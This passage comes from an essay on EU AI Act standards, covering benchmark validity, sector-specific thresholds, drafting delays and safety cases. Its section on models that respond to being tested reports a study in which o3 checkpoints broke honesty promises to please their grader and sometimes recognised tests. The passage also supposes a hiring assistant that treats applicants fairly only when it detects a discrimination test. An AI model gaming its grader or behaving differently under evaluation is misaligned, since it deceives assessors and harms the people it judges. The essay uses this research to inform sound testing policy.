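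| Ranking emergency calls | Share of cardiac arrests ranked too low | Yes, with recordings of known outcome and a live trial | No |
| Marking exams | Difference from experienced examiners' marks | Partly, because examiners disagree | Only exam boards' own tolerances |
| Selecting job applicants | How well the chosen applicants do compared with the rejected ones | Hardly, because nobody sees the rejected ones at work | No |
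| Assessing the danger a traveller poses | Whether the traveller would have done harm | Hardly, because nobody can observe what a refused traveller would have done | No |

The gaps in the last column are the easiest to fill, since an authority could decide on a figure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out, however, that the Act neither sets an "appropriate level of accuracy" nor explains how to determine or justify one. A missing test is more serious because people lack the knowledge needed to design one, and a committee cannot supply it by voting.

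Testers can sometimes avoid the problem by testing a narrower property. Nobody can measure whether a hiring tool picks the best people, but a tester can submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name. If the tool recommends 300 applicants with German names and 240 with Turkish ones, it treats the two groups differently. This is a fairly good test of one kind of discrimination, but a tool that treats everyone equally and chooses badly would still pass.

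### Benchmarks that may not measure what they claim to

A test has construct validity if its results are evidence about what people want to know. Suppose an exam-marking system rewards length, and agrees closely with human examiners because good essays are usually long. It will also give a high mark to a 2,000-word essay that makes no sense.

Many tests of language models have weaknesses of this kind. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts assessed the benchmarks that met their criteria. They found that:

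- 78% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of these definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one example of a contested concept.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.
- 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

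One example is GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models score noticeably lower on new problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems, or close variants, were in their training data. If a standard printed a fixed set of test questions, scores on them would soon be inflated in the same way.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, and usually only one expert assessed each paper. When two experts assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers wrote most of these benchmarks to compare models in general. A provider that tests its hiring assistant on real CVs for real vacancies avoids some of the problems.

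The findings still matter for JTC 21, because the Commission defines the state of the art as accepted good practice. If five in six papers introducing a benchmark use no statistical tests, accepted practice in this field may be weak, though a standard could require more. Bean and colleagues' checklist includes defining the property precisely, sampling test cases representatively, reporting uncertainty and analysing errors. A committee could turn most of these into requirements that an assessor can check, without choosing a benchmark or a threshold.

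### Models that respond to being tested

A valid test also requires the system to behave as it does in use. A lift camera does, because nothing in it responds to being tested. High-risk systems built on general-purpose models, such as a hiring assistant that uses a large language model, may behave differently when tested.

Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually another program, scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what the developers intended or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the outputs which the model has learned.

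Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise it had made to be honest.

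| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about its grader. The versions tested were unreleased and had no safety training, and the trend was weaker on some of the team's other tasks. The result shows that reinforcement learning can produce this tendency, but it does not measure how common the tendency is in products.

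If a hiring assistant behaved differently when it recognised a test, it might treat applicants equally when the CVs looked like a discrimination test, such as 1,000 pairs that differ only in the name, and less equally at other times. The provider's test would be formally valid, but its result would be misleading. Telling the model what the grader prefers does not solve the problem, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised such an instruction as a test and answered accordingly.

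The car industry had a comparable problem. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and pollute less during it. After the fraud came to light in 2015, the EU added tests on ordinary roads. An AI standard could likewise require providers to compare test results with a sample of real decisions. But a language model could behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to, so investigators might find no instruction or email that revealed it.

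A standard could also require the two-copy method, but a company that only rents access to a model usually cannot retrain it this way, so the model's developer would have to run the test and share the result. For these systems, the fourth premise is stronger than it first appears, because even a realistic test with a large sample may not predict how they behave in use.

### One standard for exam marking and border control

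JTC 21 is writing horizontal standards, which apply to all sectors. CEN-CENELEC describe EN 18286 as "not specific to any sector", and the other standards on the Commission's list are meant to work the same way. Using the same standard for every sector is reasonable for keeping records or planning tests, but it works much less well for deciding what result is good enough, as two uses from Annex III show.

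Suppose software that marks exams is right 99% of the time. Of 10,000 students, 100 get the wrong mark, and they can ask an examiner to look again. Now suppose border software that looks for dangerous travellers is also right 99% of the time, for dangerous and harmless people alike. If ten travellers in a million are dangerous, it will probably flag all ten, along with about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one flag in 1,000 will be correct. Some of the harmless people flagged may be fleeing persecution and have no second chance.

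Exam marking and border control also differ in how anyone could establish the right answer. An exam board can have three examiners mark the same essay, but a border authority that refuses someone entry never finds out whether the refusal was right. A single accuracy threshold for both would be impossibly strict for the exam board or meaningless for the border authority.

Bisconti and Galisai conclude that horizontal standards cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector. They propose using these standards to define the methods and types of evidence, and a separate profile for each sector to set the thresholds. A profile for software that prioritises patients could set a minimum sensitivity for a given frequency of the disease. It could also require the software's confidence to be accurate in every demographic group, so that 80% of patients given an 80% chance of having the disease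 do have it. Railway engineers could use the same tests with different thresholds.

A profile for exam marking could similarly specify how many examiners must mark the test essays and how far the software's marks may differ from theirs. One for border control could set a maximum number of false alarms per 100,000 travellers and require officers to record why they accepted each flag. Each profile would replace a general duty with something an assessor could check, though neither would make it easier to discover the right answer at the border.

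The JRC wanted standards that are prescriptive and work across sectors, a combination that Tamponi and colleagues call "hardly feasible". However, one practical reason to keep sector rules few is that dozens of profiles would need dozens of expert groups, and JTC 21 has struggled to find enough experts for the general standards. Another risk, according to Bisconti and Galisai, is that the sector's regulator and the digital regulator might each assume the other is checking a particular safeguard.

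The law now provides for some sector-specific standards, but mainly for the sectors that need them least. In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law. These should build on standards that the Commission has already cited, so they will probably come later than the general ones. They will help makers of lifts and medical devices, who already have sector standards and experienced laboratories. The request does not cover exam marking or border control, because neither comes under a product law.

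### Drafting time and the pace of AI

The Commission sent its first request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and cited the first standard nearly three and a half years later. In that time, developers released several generations of more capable models and greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues published their study in July 2026, two months after the drafts on risk management and cybersecurity went to public enquiry. Tamponi and colleagues note that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, whereas CEN and CENELEC normally review a standard every five years.

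Some parts of a standard go out of date faster than others. A list of attacks on language models may be out of date before the Commission has cited the standard, whereas a rule that providers must fix the sample size before a test will still be sound in 20 years. Bisconti and Galisai therefore suggest that standards require providers to use collections of realistic stress tests and update them periodically. Where nobody knows the right threshold, a provider could release the system in stages and watch for early signs of harm.

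This approach keeps a standard up to date, but if the standard merely requires testing against "current" attacks, the provider has to decide which ones count. The faster the technology changes, the more a lasting standard has to consist of process requirements, and meeting these alone cannot show that a particular system is safe.

### What speaks for standards anyway

Sceptics are right that conformity will not prove that a system is safe, and for hiring and border control it may be fairly weak evidence of safety. But this does not show that the EU would be better off without standards, which depends on what providers and authorities would do if there were none.

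Much harm comes from neglect rather than difficult science. The hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis model could have discovered its weaknesses by testing it on their own records. Even if nobody agrees on the ideal test, a process requirement catches a provider that never tested its product on women, has no plan for a server failure or cannot find its test report. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes EN 18286, which the consumer organisation ANEC helped to write, as translating the law into "practical processes which can be verified".

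Shared tests also make claims comparable. If two companies test their hiring assistants on different CVs and use different measures, a customer cannot tell which is better. With a common method, even an imperfect one, the customer can see that one assistant treats the paired CVs differently twice as often as the other. Comparison is harder with language models because the same input can produce different outputs. Bisconti and Galisai propose requiring measured results to stay stable when conditions vary within set limits, rather than requiring laboratories to get identical outputs. A laboratory might run each CV 20 times, report how often the recommendation changed, and give a confidence interval for the result. Another laboratory could then check whether its own figures fell within the same range.

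Standards can also be revised. If researchers discover that a grading system can easily pass a test by rewarding long essays, the standards bodies can correct the test for every provider at once. Revision takes time, but so would leaving authorities and courts in 27 countries to settle the meaning of the Act's vague wording one case at a time.

The sceptic can fairly reply that a weak standard could be worse than none, because it relieves the provider of having to prove compliance and gives the public little in return. How serious this problem is depends on how carefully the Commission limits each citation. A standard that only tells providers how to choose and report an accuracy metric could still be useful if the Commission cited it for those steps alone, but the sceptic's argument would apply in full if the Commission cited it for the whole accuracy requirement.

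### Safety cases

A safety case, which is a type of assurance case, could fill part of the gap between a general standard and a particular system. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. The argument divides one main claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. Standards for cars, aircraft software and self-driving vehicles already promote assurance cases.

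For the ambulance software, the main claim might be that cardiac arrest patients in one control room get help at least as quickly as they did before. The provider would have to support several smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software recognises at least 99% of cardiac arrests | A test on recordings, with the sample size fixed in advance |
| The recordings resemble this control room's calls | A comparison of languages, ages and phone quality |
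| Dispatchers act on correct alerts and correct wrong rankings | A trial in a working control room |
| Patients still get help if the software fails | Timed exercises with the servers switched off |
| The provider will notice if performance falls | Monthly checks against hospital and death records |

A safety case lets a reader see which step in the argument is weakest. In the Copenhagen study, the model recognised more cardiac arrests in recordings than dispatchers did, but the trial did not show that its alerts helped dispatchers. In a safety case, the claim that alerts help dispatchers would have had no evidence until the trial, and a critical reader would have noticed the gap. A folder of successful test reports can hide such a gap because it does not show which report is missing.

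A safety case also suits a system that no sector standard covers, because the provider has to explain why its tests and limits are right for that use. Bisconti and Galisai want providers to state the remaining risk in the safety case and to update the case whenever they retrain the model or conditions change. They say assessors would need a common template and vocabulary to challenge the reasoning, and that these will take time to develop. JTC 21 could include such a template in a later standard. The provider would still choose the claims, but an assessor could insist on evidence for each one.

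Safety cases have failed badly before. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

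An AI provider selling a product has at least as much reason to want a particular answer. The best protection is review by a competent person who did not write the safety case and is free to reject it, but the Act does not require this for software used in hiring, exam marking or emergency calls.
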